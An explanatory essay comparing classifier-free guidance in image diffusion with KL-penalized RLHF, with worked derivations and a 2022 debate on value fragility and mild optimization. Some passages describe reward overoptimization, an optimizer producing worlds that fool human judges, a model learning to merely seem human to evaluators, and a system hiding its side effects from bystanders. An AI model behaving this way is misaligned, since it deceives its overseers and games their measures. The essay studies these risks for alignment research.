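# Optimization pressure against a learned prior: what guided image generation shows about KL-penalized AI and fragile values

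## What are value fragility, mild optimization and a penalty for leaving a prior?

Optimization against a learned prior means pushing a system toward a goal while keeping its outputs close to those a trained model makes likely. In image generators, a model trained on many photographs keeps the pictures realistic while a second signal pushes them toward a label or a written prompt. AI companies train chatbots similarly, rewarding answers that people like and penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier behavior.

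The arrangement also matters to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, and some researchers expect that a powerful system pursuing an incomplete version would destroy most of what people care about. A prior already helps keep image generators away from the bizarre pictures that an unrestrained search finds, and something similar might restrain a stronger optimizer.

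### Value fragility

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimized for almost the right values, with some part missing or wrong, could be worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave it its best-known form in 2009, in *Value is Fragile*. Without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", Yudkowsky wrote, the future will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.)

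Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all of human value, but without the human dislike of repetition, would find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. On this view, human boredom is a quirk of evolution that other minds need not share. Most goal-maximizers would explore only as much as is useful for their goals, then spend the rest of their time on the best option found so far. Yudkowsky allows that some omissions would be survivable, but says that more than one possible omission would ruin everything. He mostly states this thesis in the essay rather than defending it. He says the defense ran through about three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

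Value fragility combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that human values are intricate, so any attempt to specify or teach them will probably miss something. The second is that a small error in the values becomes a disaster once something optimizes hard for them. A thermostat with a slightly wrong target wastes only a little fuel, even if the right target was hard to choose. *On the fragility of values* accepts the first claim and plays down the second. It argues that human values are fairly robust once they are completely specified, and that an agent that maximized them together with some further goal would still run a good world. One reader replied that even leaving a value out need not be fatal, since the modern economy makes plenty of carbon dioxide without aiming to.

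In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. This isn't specific to machines, since two people's values might diverge in the same way. But the claim depends largely on the optimization being extreme, which a prior might change.

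The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Taylor et al. (2016), gave a reason to expect extreme optimization to go wrong. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for even a small gain in the objective. If people care about one of those omitted variables, they may hate the result.

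### Mild optimization

If hard optimization turns small errors into disasters, an obvious response is to optimize less hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates the aim with an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and then stops, rather than filling galaxies with pink cars or working on the twentieth decimal place of its score.

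It is hard to turn "just maximize less" into a rule that a machine could follow. Suppose the designers cap the goal, so that the system earns 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car earns nothing extra, but the system still has a reason to make a million spares. It can never be quite certain that the first car is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance.

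Suppose instead that a system accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, which researchers call satisficing. It could choose a modest plan, but it could also choose an extreme one that meets the same threshold. Taylor et al. give the example of a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the task.

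Penalizing side effects has a related weakness. The system may try as hard as it can to eliminate them, for example by keeping bystanders from noticing it.

Engineers have cruder restraints, such as stopping training early or limiting how many moves ahead a chess program can search so that a human opponent has a chance. Taylor et al. observed that many AI systems in 2016 were mild simply because they were weak. That restraint fades as systems improve. Machine learning has standard ways to penalize a quantity that grows too large, known as regularization, and Arbital lists "regularized optimization" as another name for mild optimization. But penalizing excessive optimization requires measuring it, and Taylor et al. named this as the deeper obstacle because they knew of no settled way to do it.

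In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, described the quantilizer, an agent with a setting, *q*, for how hard it optimizes. It picks at random from the top fraction *q* of actions drawn from a prior, ranked by expected reward. The prior might be the actions that a person would plausibly take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. With *q* = 0.01, the agent draws at random from the best 1% of those actions. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), calls the result a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At *q* = 1 the agent imitates the prior, as *When to use quantilization* points out, and it optimizes harder as *q* shrinks. Taylor also proved that the harm grows no faster than 1/*q*.

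A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, because that action has very low probability under the prior. The method therefore depends on the choice of prior, which Taylor et al. saw as the main difficulty: a random draw from the whole prior has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job.

### Image generators and the guidance scale

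In image generation, the prior is learned from data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines deep generative models as neural networks that learn a probability distribution from examples so that they can produce new, similar ones. A distribution learned from photographs gives high probability to arrangements of pixels that look like photographs and almost none to static. This learned distribution is the prior, written p0.

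Many image generators draw from their prior by diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to real images and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image remains. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used 250 such steps in most of its experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

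A classifier, by contrast, takes a picture and returns a probability for each label, such as "corgi". One could try to get a picture of a corgi from the classifier alone by adjusting pixels to maximize the corgi probability. This is called activation maximization, a search for the input that most strongly activates a chosen output or unit of a network, with or without a prior on inputs.

Taylor et al. explain why the search goes wrong when there is no prior. They imagine a machine that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must make whatever its classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver. The search leads to strange edge cases because the training set included few objects like them. Adding such objects with the right labels helps only so far, since the search can find new ones.

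Guidance combines a diffusion sampler with a classifier. At each step the sampler removes noise as before, and it also shifts the picture in the direction that raises the probability of the wanted label. The guidance scale, *w*, multiplies that shift. If x_t is the half-finished picture and y is the label, the sampler follows

∇ log p0(x_t) + *w* ∇ log p(y | x_t),

where ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. The left-hand term leads toward realistic pictures and the right-hand term toward the label.

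Dhariwal and Nichol tried this on a model that had learned from images without labels. At *w* = 1, the value that follows from the rules of probability, the classifier gave the desired labels a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like the intended classes. Raising *w* fixed this and brought the classifier's probability to nearly 100%. Pictures of Pembroke Welsh corgis made at *w* = 10 matched the breed much better than those made at *w* = 1. Higher settings also made the pictures less varied, and Dhariwal and Nichol describe guidance as a knob for trading variety against how well the pictures match the class.

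Ho and Salimans (2022) then removed the separate classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their model learns to remove noise both with and without the label, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. On the scale that Lai and colleagues use, *w* = 0 ignores the prompt, *w* = 1 follows it as the network learned to, and higher values follow it more strongly. The method has since spread well beyond image diffusion, according to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026).

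### Reward training and the KL penalty

A language model is also a generative model, because it gives a probability to every possible answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts those probabilities toward answers that people prefer. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect human judgments on pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores determines how often people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer, which is about 73% of the time for a gap of 1 point and about 88% for a gap of 2. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher. The reference policy is the model before this final step, and it serves as the prior.

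The score is a proxy reward, the measured objective that the algorithm optimizes. The true reward is what the designers want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when the two diverge. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the true reward stops rising. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

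Maximizing reward would cause a problem even if the reward model were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all of its probability on the single best-scoring text. The model would produce that text every time, rather like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. In practice, milder versions of this collapse have made output less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarization and dialogue.

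The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Instead of the expected reward alone, the algorithm maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ p0),

where β sets the price of departing from the prior. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each outcome, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

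Take a fair coin as the prior and shift it to 90% heads:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

The KL divergence of a coin that always lands heads from a fair coin is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, since moving from a 90% coin to a fair one gives 0.51 nats and the reverse gives 0.37. If a policy can produce an outcome that the prior gives no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. It is much smaller for outcomes that are merely rare, and a policy that always gives a reply with a one-in-a-million chance under the prior has a divergence of only 13.8 nats.

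Now suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0, and β = 0.455. The best policy produces heads 90% of the time. Moving there from the fair coin adds 0.40 to the expected reward and 0.17 to the penalty, a net gain of 0.23. Moving to certain heads adds 0.50 to the expected reward and 0.32 to the penalty, a net gain of only 0.18.

That policy is a tilted distribution, which is the prior reweighted by the exponential of λ times the reward, then normalized so that the probabilities sum to 1. λ is the optimization pressure, the weight given to the objective relative to the prior. For a KL penalty, λ = 1/β, so in the coin example it is about 2.2. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the odds of heads rise from 1:1 to 9:1. For guidance, λ is the scale *w*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.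 *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take a series of actions.

Designers can also set a KL budget, which caps the total divergence, instead of penalizing each nat. How much either method improves safety depends on the errors in the proxy. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal fortunes but not human heights, extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy may reach enormous errors with only a small KL divergence.

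Still, divergence from a prior provides the numerical measure that mild optimization lacked, though an imperfect one. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods of optimization, because some produce far more KL divergence than others for the same gain in reward.

Lai and colleagues cover guidance and reward training in a single chapter, as ways of steering a generative model. The two methods are clearly similar, but it is less clear whether a prior that keeps images realistic shows how to keep an optimizer of imperfect values safe. An image prior is learned from a great many real pictures, and when it fails, the result is an ugly image. An agent pursuing imperfect values would need a prior over actions, and its failures could be permanent.

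## Who drew the comparison, and what is the argument?

The comparison between guided image generation and KL-penalized reward training came out of a 2022 dispute about pictures of faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) listed holes in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, including its claim that human values are fragile. Grace suggested that one could just as well call human faces fragile, since a face with no nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. Yet a network that learns from photographs of faces does not leave out the nose. If machine learning can capture something as intricate as a face, it may be able to capture human values too.

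Nate Soares of MIRI was not persuaded. He accepted that an AI can learn what a face is, but said that the most facelike image it could produce would not look very human. On this view, ordinary samples from a face generator are little evidence about whether values are fragile, because generating them involves no hard search for the most facelike image.

"Most facelike" is ambiguous, and the people who replied to Soares online interpreted it in different ways. One took it to mean the face with the highest probability density under the generator. Another, apparently Leo Gao, the lead author of the overoptimization study described above, took it to mean the image that scores highest on some measure of being a face, and thought only this meaning mattered for AI safety. Someone who wants an excellent essay, for example, wants the one that scores highest on their test of quality rather than the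 most probable human essay, so the test has to be sound.

### Sampling or maximizing

Gao objected that Grace's analogy compares two different kinds of function. A face generator draws samples from a distribution, while a model of human values would score possible states of the world so that we could search for states with high scores. The scores therefore have to stay accurate even when something is searching for their errors. Gao considered that much harder than modeling typical cases, which is all a generator has to do to produce ordinary faces.

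Jacob Cannell, who favors building AI on the model of the brain, replied that Soares's description fit DeepDream, not guided diffusion. DeepDream, an earlier Google program, altered pictures to strengthen a classifier's response, which amounted to maximizing a score. Guided diffusion combines a model of realistic images with a discriminator, the debaters' word for any network that scores an output or matches it to a description. Cannell argued that both are necessary because a discriminator learns only the boundaries between categories. It could not write a good essay by itself, just as an image classifier cannot paint. To get a good essay, he said, you sample from the distribution of good essays. He thought an AI could plan similarly, with one network generating realistic futures and another steering toward the desirable ones.

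Gao then wrote that guidance does put optimization pressure on "faciness", but that the need to stay close to the prior limits this pressure. Gao compared this to training a language model with RLHF for essay quality, with a KL penalty to keep it close to ordinary text. Gao agreed with Cannell that staying close to the prior keeps images realistic and that removing this restraint produces nightmarish ones.

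But according to Gao, the restraint works by giving up quality to keep images typical of the training pictures. Faces lose little quality because they are common in those pictures, and Gao predicted that a model trained on everything except faces would struggle to make good ones.

Another reader found it extraordinary to suppose that more regularization always makes performance worse. Both sides have a point, because "performance" can mean the proxy reward or the true reward. A heavier KL penalty can never raise the best policy's expected proxy reward. In the earlier coin example, doubling β cuts the share of heads from 90% to 75%. The designers lose by this if heads is exactly what they want, but they may be better off if heads only looks like what they want.

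### Who turns up the pressure?

The faces Grace had linked to came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains a generator against a discriminator that tries to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. Another participant in the debate pointed out that searching for the image such a discriminator rates most confidently as a face would probably produce something horrifying. The participant also doubted that copying a distribution could take a system past human performance, and argued that going further would require something like reinforcement learning, which soon shows the failures that safety researchers worry about.

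Cannell answered that people could run such a search but usually don't, unless they want something horrifying. On this view, turning up the discriminator's weight until the pictures become bizarre is like building a great AI and then deliberately crippling it. Engineers who want better results should improve the networks themselves. A larger generator makes more realistic images, and a better discriminator steers more accurately toward the prompt.

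Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, had raised the same failure in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez about Grace's post, which Fernandez liked more than Erdil did. In Erdil's example, from chemistry, researchers train a classifier to predict a property of proteins, then search for the protein with the highest predicted value, and they get garbage. As with the imagined screwdrivers, the search moves away from familiar examples. That is hard to avoid here because the goal is to find a protein that doesn't exist yet.

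Cannell objected that nobody uses image models this way. Erdil replied that people avoid the technique because they know it fails, and that the failure illustrates the danger of attaching a powerful optimizer to a model that is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Erdil and Fernandez also found two differences between faces and values that have little to do with the choice of weight. People can judge a picture of a face almost flawlessly, but they can easily be wrong about whether a plan, or a whole state of the world, is good. Fernandez thought this made the problem less about the complexity of human values and more about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows in cases humans can't check.

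The other difference is how much harm a mistake can do. If an image generator fails once in a million pictures, its engineers can look at the bad picture and fix the model. Erdil thought the same error rate would be unacceptable in a system whose decisions could do unlimited harm. Fernandez had expected perhaps 70% of superintelligent systems to aim for a worthless world, and so would have been pleased with that rate. Erdil replied that many such systems would make many decisions. If each decision carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million decisions is about 63%.

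Erdil saw the same concern in Yudkowsky's boredom example, where a powerful optimizer acts on a mistaken value and nobody gets the chance to correct it. But Erdil did not expect most failures to leave the universe worthless. Erdil thought a more likely result was an AI that behaves as intended nearly all the time but does great damage in a few situations.

### The argument as five premises

The debate contains the pieces of an argument for mild optimization, though none of the participants put it forward in this form:

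1. Guided image generation and KL-penalized reward training both optimize an objective against a learned prior.
2. With images, moderate pressure gives good results and extreme pressure gives grotesque ones.
3. The same holds when the objective is a reward for behavior.
4. Fragile values are therefore safe under moderate pressure.
5. Moderate pressure is enough for what people want from AI.

Gao asserted the first premise outright. Cannell accepted that a prior and an objective work together in both cases, but described the result as sampling rather than a conflict between the two. They disagree less than it seems, because the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty by Korbak and colleagues allows the same distribution to be described either way. Erdil saw ordinary image generators as only learned distributions, but discussed adding a reward-seeking agent and using the distribution to restrain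 it, as the premise describes.

All three accepted what the second premise says about images but disagreed about how much it matters. Cannell blamed the grotesque pictures on a badly chosen setting. That is fair for images, because anyone can see the damage and turn the weight down, but this remedy depends on someone noticing the problem.

They disagreed more about whether the comparison extends from images to behavior. Gao applied the tradeoff directly to essays. Cannell said that diffusion planners show it too, since their plans score higher but become less realistic as the discriminator's weight rises. Cannell did not think this was dangerous, because an unrealistic plan fails. The danger, in Cannell's view, was a realistic plan for something terrible, like a lifelike picture of a corpse in answer to a request for a happy child, and that would result from a weak discriminator or badly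 chosen settings. Erdil rejected extending the comparison to high-stakes behavior because an AI acting in the world would meet far less familiar situations than an image generator does, and its mistakes would do more harm.

This part of the debate involved some guesswork in 2022. Cannell was at first unsure whether anyone had tried planning by diffusion. One critic thought it was far worse at finding rare plans with very high value than tree search, the method game-playing programs use to explore possible moves. The critic added that tree search optimizes so hard that it exploits errors in its model of the world. Cannell replied that tree search would not scale to general intelligence.

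Diffusion planning has since become an established field. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, wrote that many studies had shown impressive performance, but that the reasons for it were unclear and design choices were highly inconsistent. Researchers can therefore now test the third premise on planners as well as on language models. But good performance on a planning task doesn't show whether the premise is true, because the premise is about what happens when the objective is wrong.

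No one really defended the fourth premise. Cannell was the most optimistic of the three about safety, but based that optimism on better discriminators, retrained as the planner grows stronger, and on testing AI systems inside sealed simulations, and very little on moderate pressure. Gao wanted to settle first whether strong optimization goes wrong without any restraint. To make the case as favorable as possible, Gao imagined replacing the learned discriminator with many perfect human judges. Gao still expected the optimizer to produce worlds that look good to the judges but are not, unless fooling them is at least as hard as the task itself. Cannell saw no reason for an AI to create such deceptive worlds, and trusted the simulations to prevent deception.

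Erdil doubted that a prior would help enough. A prior learned from human actions includes human mistakes, and it gives some probability to building a maximizer, since a person might try that. Erdil also worried that a network trained to act like a human might learn instead to seem human to its evaluators. Cannell replied that nobody had yet seen this problem in agents trained by imitation to play Minecraft.

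The first three premises also don't give the fourth enough support. In image generation, engineers found the "moderate" setting by trying several and seeing which produced good pictures. For an agent with imperfect values, someone would have to find the safe range without first seeing the disasters outside it, or show by argument where it ends. The fourth premise also assumes that the reward's errors are small everywhere near the prior, which good pictures of corgis can't establish for a reward model trained on something else.

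A similar argument about language models appeared in 2023. GPT-4 appeared to understand human values fairly well, and some people concluded that researchers at MIRI should expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. This strengthens Grace's original point that networks can learn complicated things. It supports the fourth premise less, because Gao had already granted that a sufficiently powerful AI could work out what people value, and thought the difficulty was making the AI want to act on it. Designers who know how well a model understands values still don't know how hard they can safely optimize its score.

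Gao objected most firmly to the fifth premise, arguing that most good futures would look very strange from the present and that a system held near what is typical could not reach them. Gao also argued that, because an AI's model of the world is imperfect, a penalty meant to rule out bizarre outcomes might in practice rule out unfamiliar plans, including unfamiliar plans for achieving ordinary things. Erdil made the related point that a system that only learns which actions humans would take might act faster and more cheaply than they do, but would never find a good plan that no human would have thought of.

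Cannell answered that the planning model would not stay fixed. It could train on both records of human behavior and futures simulated by its own world model, and so gradually learn to do things nobody had done. Cannell added that humans have little trouble planning for strange futures.

This reply allows for novelty by letting the prior change. An image generator's prior stays tied to real photographs, which is why it resists a discriminator's errors. A planner that retrains on its own simulations has no such fixed reference, and Cannell acknowledged that its plans would drift increasingly toward whatever the discriminator rewards. He expected that designers could adjust for the drift. If they can't, the planner could end up far from where it started, even if each round of training applied only moderate pressure.

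## Is a guidance scale the same thing as the strength of a KL penalty?

In theory, the guidance scale *w* plays the same role as 1/β in a KL penalty, because both methods have the same target distribution, the prior reweighted by the exponential of a reward. This supports the argument's first premise, that both methods optimize an objective against a learned prior. But the match covers only the target distribution. Much still depends on what serves as the reward, what counts as the prior, and whether the system samples from the distribution or searches for its peak.

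### From the penalty to the tilted distribution

Write π for the policy, so that π(x) is the probability of output x. Reward training with a KL penalty looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖p0),

where E is the average over outputs drawn from π. The KL divergence is also an average over those outputs, of ln(π(x)/p0(x)), so the two terms combine:

J(π) = E[r(x) − β ln(π(x)/p0(x))].

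Since r(x) is the same as β ln exp(r(x)/β), everything inside the average can go into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β·E[ln(π(x) / (p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)))].

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the weights p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β), except that those weights don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(x) = p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

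Z depends on the prior, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The tilted distribution π* is therefore the unique best policy.

We can check this with the coin from earlier. With β = 0.455, Z is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the best possible score is 0.455 × ln 5, or about 0.73. The fair coin scores 0.50, so the net gain is 0.23, as before.

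The derivation doesn't depend on what x is, so it covers the agents in *Agentic Monte Carlo* as well as single answers. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) applies it to image generators by treating each denoising step as an action.

The formula also shows how the prior restrains the optimizer. For any two outputs, the tilt multiplies their prior odds by the exponential of λ times the difference in their rewards. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the reward's units. As β grows, the policy returns to the prior. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes that as β shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs within the prior's support. The support includes every output the prior doesn't rule out completely, so even an output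 that is very unlikely under the prior can end up with nearly all the probability.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues reach the same distribution through Bayes' rule. Suppose the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, and β = 1. The exponential of the reward is then that probability. Multiplying this probability by the prior and normalizing gives the distribution of texts, given that they are inoffensive. If the original model writes two replies equally often, and the first has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the second 30%, the updated model writes the first three times as often as the second.

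On this reading, the KL penalty brings the prior into the update. Without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the best-scoring outputs.

Collapse may not always be bad. An agent that acts only once should arguably take the best action, and someone who wants ten different answers could include variety in the reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that a translator or summarizer may need only one output, but they reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

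A stronger reason to keep the prior is that the reward may be wrong. Treating training as Bayesian inference doesn't correct a wrong reward, because Bayes' rule takes the evidence as sound. If a reward model gives nonsense a high score, a correct update makes nonsense more likely. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit such errors. They also note that training can fail because the designers choose the wrong target distribution or because the algorithm misses the right one. A better algorithm fixes only the second problem.

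### What guidance uses as a reward

As described earlier, a classifier-guided sampler follows the sum of two gradients. That is the gradient of a sum, so the sampler is climbing

log p0(x) + *w* log p(y | x),

which is the logarithm of p0(x)·p(y | x)^*w*. If the reward is r(x) = log p(y | x), this is p0(x)·exp(*w*·r(x)), the tilted distribution with λ = *w* and β = 1/*w*. At *w* = 1 it is Bayes' rule, and gives the distribution of pictures with the label y.

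Higher values of *w* amplify differences between the classifier's probabilities, as Dhariwal and Nichol point out. Suppose two pictures are equally likely under the prior, and the classifier gives "corgi" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. At *w* = 1, the first picture is 1.8 times as likely as the second under the tilted distribution. At *w* = 10, it is 1.8^10, or about 357, times as likely.

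However, the classifier's reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't exceed zero. A picture to which the classifier already assigns a 99% probability can gain only about 0.01 more. A reward model's score for an essay may have no upper limit. Two systems with the same λ can therefore behave quite differently, because one soon has little reward left to gain.

Classifier-free guidance gets its reward from the image model itself. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) equals log p0(x | y) − log p0(x), plus a term that is the same for every picture. Substituting this into the target gives

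p0(x)^(1−*w*) · p0(x | y)^*w*,

and the sampler follows

∇ log p0(x_t) + *w* [∇ log p0(x_t | y) − ∇ log p0(x_t)].

Here *w* is the scale introduced earlier, and *w* = 1 is the ordinary prompted model. Ho and Salimans use 0 for the ordinary prompted model, so a setting of 3 in their paper is *w* = 4 here. These formulas describe the target. How far the output of real samplers is from that target is an open problem, according to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026).

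### Which prior?

The conversion from *w* to β also depends on which model is treated as the prior. λ is *w* if the prior is the unprompted model and *w* − 1 if it is the prompted model, because *w* = 1 leaves the prompted model unchanged. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a standard guidance scale of 4.5, which corresponds to β = 0.22 relative to the unprompted model and β = 0.29 relative to the prompted one.

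In *Diff-Instruct++*, Luo (2024) took the prompted model as the reference and found that the guidance scale equals 1 + 1/β. Luo concluded that classifier-free guidance is "secretly doing RLHF". The hidden reward is how much more probable a picture is with the prompt than without it, added up over all the levels of noise. "RLHF" is a loose name for this, since nobody rates any pictures and the reward comes from the difference between two of the model's own predictions. Luo's theorem is about training a generator that makes a picture in one step to copy a guided diffusion model.

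One can instead treat guidance as part of the prior. In *When Anchors Shift the Target*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare a KL penalty toward a guided model with one toward the same model without guidance. The two are equivalent if the second comes with an added reward for pictures that guidance makes more likely. They prefer the guided model as the reference because it preserves visual quality that a task reward may not measure.

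So you can't tell from β alone how much optimization has gone into a system, because the reference policy may already be tilted. If engineers train a model to its optimum at λ = 1, then use the result as the prior for another round with the same reward at λ = 1, the final policy is the original prior tilted at λ = 2. Ten such rounds give λ = 10, even though the penalty looks moderate in each round. The drift Cannell acknowledged in a planner that retrains on its own simulations can build up this way.

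Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, used this to let users change the strength of the KL penalty without retraining. They took an image model and a version of it trained on a reward, then multiplied the difference between the two by a scale *w*, as classifier-free guidance does. If the trained version has reached the optimum for its KL coefficient β, the resulting mixture targets the optimum for β/*w*.

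Jin and colleagues first checked this on a one-dimensional distribution with two humps, where they could compute the right answer, and the samples closely matched it. They then tried it on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained to draw legible text. Accuracy was 54.3% for the original model, 88.6% for the trained one, and 93.0% with *w* raised to 2.8. A separate score for visual appeal fell from 5.40 to 5.20 to 5.00. Changing *w* clearly works as a control, but this experiment can't confirm the exact figure of β/*w* because the optimum of the training algorithm, GRPO, has a different formula.

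Another of their results doesn't fit the theory. For a model trained to make images that are hard to compress, the measured ratio rose to 1.43 at *w* = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at *w* = 3. In an exact tilted distribution, the expected reward never falls as λ rises, because its rate of change equals the variance of the reward, which can't be negative. So either the training had not reached its optimum or the sampler did not sample from the intended distribution.

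### A bell curve under pressure

The simplest case with exact answers has a standard bell curve as the prior, written N(0,1) for a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a reward equal to x itself. The tilted distribution is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) · exp(λx) = exp(−(x − λ)²/2) · exp(λ²/2).

The last factor doesn't depend on x, so normalizing removes it. What remains is N(λ,1), the same bell curve moved λ units to the right. Its KL divergence from the prior is λ²/2. The expected reward rises from 0 to λ, so

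reward gained = √(2·KL).

At λ = 1, the policy's average reward rises by 1 unit and its KL divergence from the prior is 0.5 nats. About one draw in six from the prior scores at least as high as this new average, so a typical output is still ordinary under the prior. At λ = 4, the reward gain is four times as large, at 4 units, but the divergence is sixteen times as large, at 8 nats, and only about one draw in 32,000 from the prior reaches the new average.

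Korbak and colleagues mention an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. They say that the Bayesian account does not yet explain this. One possible explanation is that rewards are normally distributed under the prior. In that case, the optimal policy raises expected reward by exactly σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Real training runs need not follow the optimum, and the relation fails if the reward is heavy-tailed.

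The example also shows that designers can learn little from a smooth curve of rising reward, because the calculation is the same whether x measures what they want or only something that usually goes along with it.

### The peak is not a typical sample

Activation maximization with a prior uses the same ingredients in a different way. It searches for the single input that maximizes

log p0(x) + λ·r(x).

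This is the logarithm of the tilted distribution, apart from the constant ln Z. The search therefore finds the distribution's peak, whereas a guided sampler is meant to draw from the whole distribution.

In one dimension the difference is small. The peak of N(λ,1) is at λ, and about two thirds of samples fall within 1 unit of it. But a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel. Suppose the prior for each pixel's value is an independent bell curve, N(0,1), and the reward is the value of the first pixel. The tilt moves the first pixel's average to λ and doesn't change the distributions of the other 9,999. The peak is the image whose first pixel is λ and whose other pixels are all 0.

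A sample differs from the peak by a random amount in every dimension. Each squared difference averages 1, so over 10,000 dimensions the squared distance averages 10,000 and the distance is about 100. Nearly every sample is between 98 and 102 units from the peak. The density at the peak is about e^5000 times higher than at a typical sample, but no sampler will ever land near it, because the region around it has so little volume.

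A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows the same effect more simply. The most probable single sequence of 10,000 flips is all heads, but that would be a strange result, because a real run has about 6,000 heads.

The peak can therefore look bizarre even when the prior is perfect and the pressure is low. In the example, the peak at λ = 0 is a uniform blank, while every ordinary picture from that prior is full of variation. This helps settle part of the dispute about the "most facelike" image. The image with the highest density under a face generator may look nothing like a normal face, but we can infer little from that about what happens when engineers raise the guidance scale.

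Raising λ also doesn't turn sampling into a search for the peak. In the 10,000-dimensional example, samples stay about 100 units from the peak at every λ, because the reward acts on one dimension and the prior still determines the distribution of the others. Images found by searching for a peak are therefore a different kind of evidence from images sampled at high guidance, even when both look grotesque.

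### Guidance as reward training for robots

If guidance and reward training share a formula, guidance should be able to improve an agent's behavior as well as generated images. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, tested this on simulated robots. Their prior is a policy that imitates recorded behavior, some of it not very good. They multiply this prior by the *w*th power of a factor that favors better actions, and sample with classifier-free guidance.

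Frans and colleagues measure how good an action is by its advantage, which is how much its expected future reward exceeds the prior policy's from the same situation. If the factor is the exponential of the advantage, the guided policy is exactly the solution to the KL-penalized problem. They also prove, more generally, that any factor that never decreases as the advantage rises gives a policy at least as good as the prior, provided the advantages and the sampling are exact.

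In one set of tests, the network learned from recordings in which each action was paired with a goal the robot later reached. At *w* = 1 it imitates actions that led to the requested goal. Frans and colleagues compared this with *w* = 3, using the same trained network:

| Task | Success at *w* = 1 | Success at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Moving one cube, using camera images | 13% | 37% |
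| Manipulating several objects, using camera images | 25% | 40% |
| Steering a humanoid through a medium maze | 8% | 19% |
| Moving a point through a maze with teleporters | 46% | 41% |
| Solving a four-by-four puzzle | 0% | 0% |

Success rates generally rose with *w*, but on some tasks they fell once *w* passed a certain point. Frans and colleagues think the policy had probably moved too far from the recorded data. Their theorem doesn't rule out such a fall, because it only compares the guided policy with the prior and assumes exact estimates, which no real network has.

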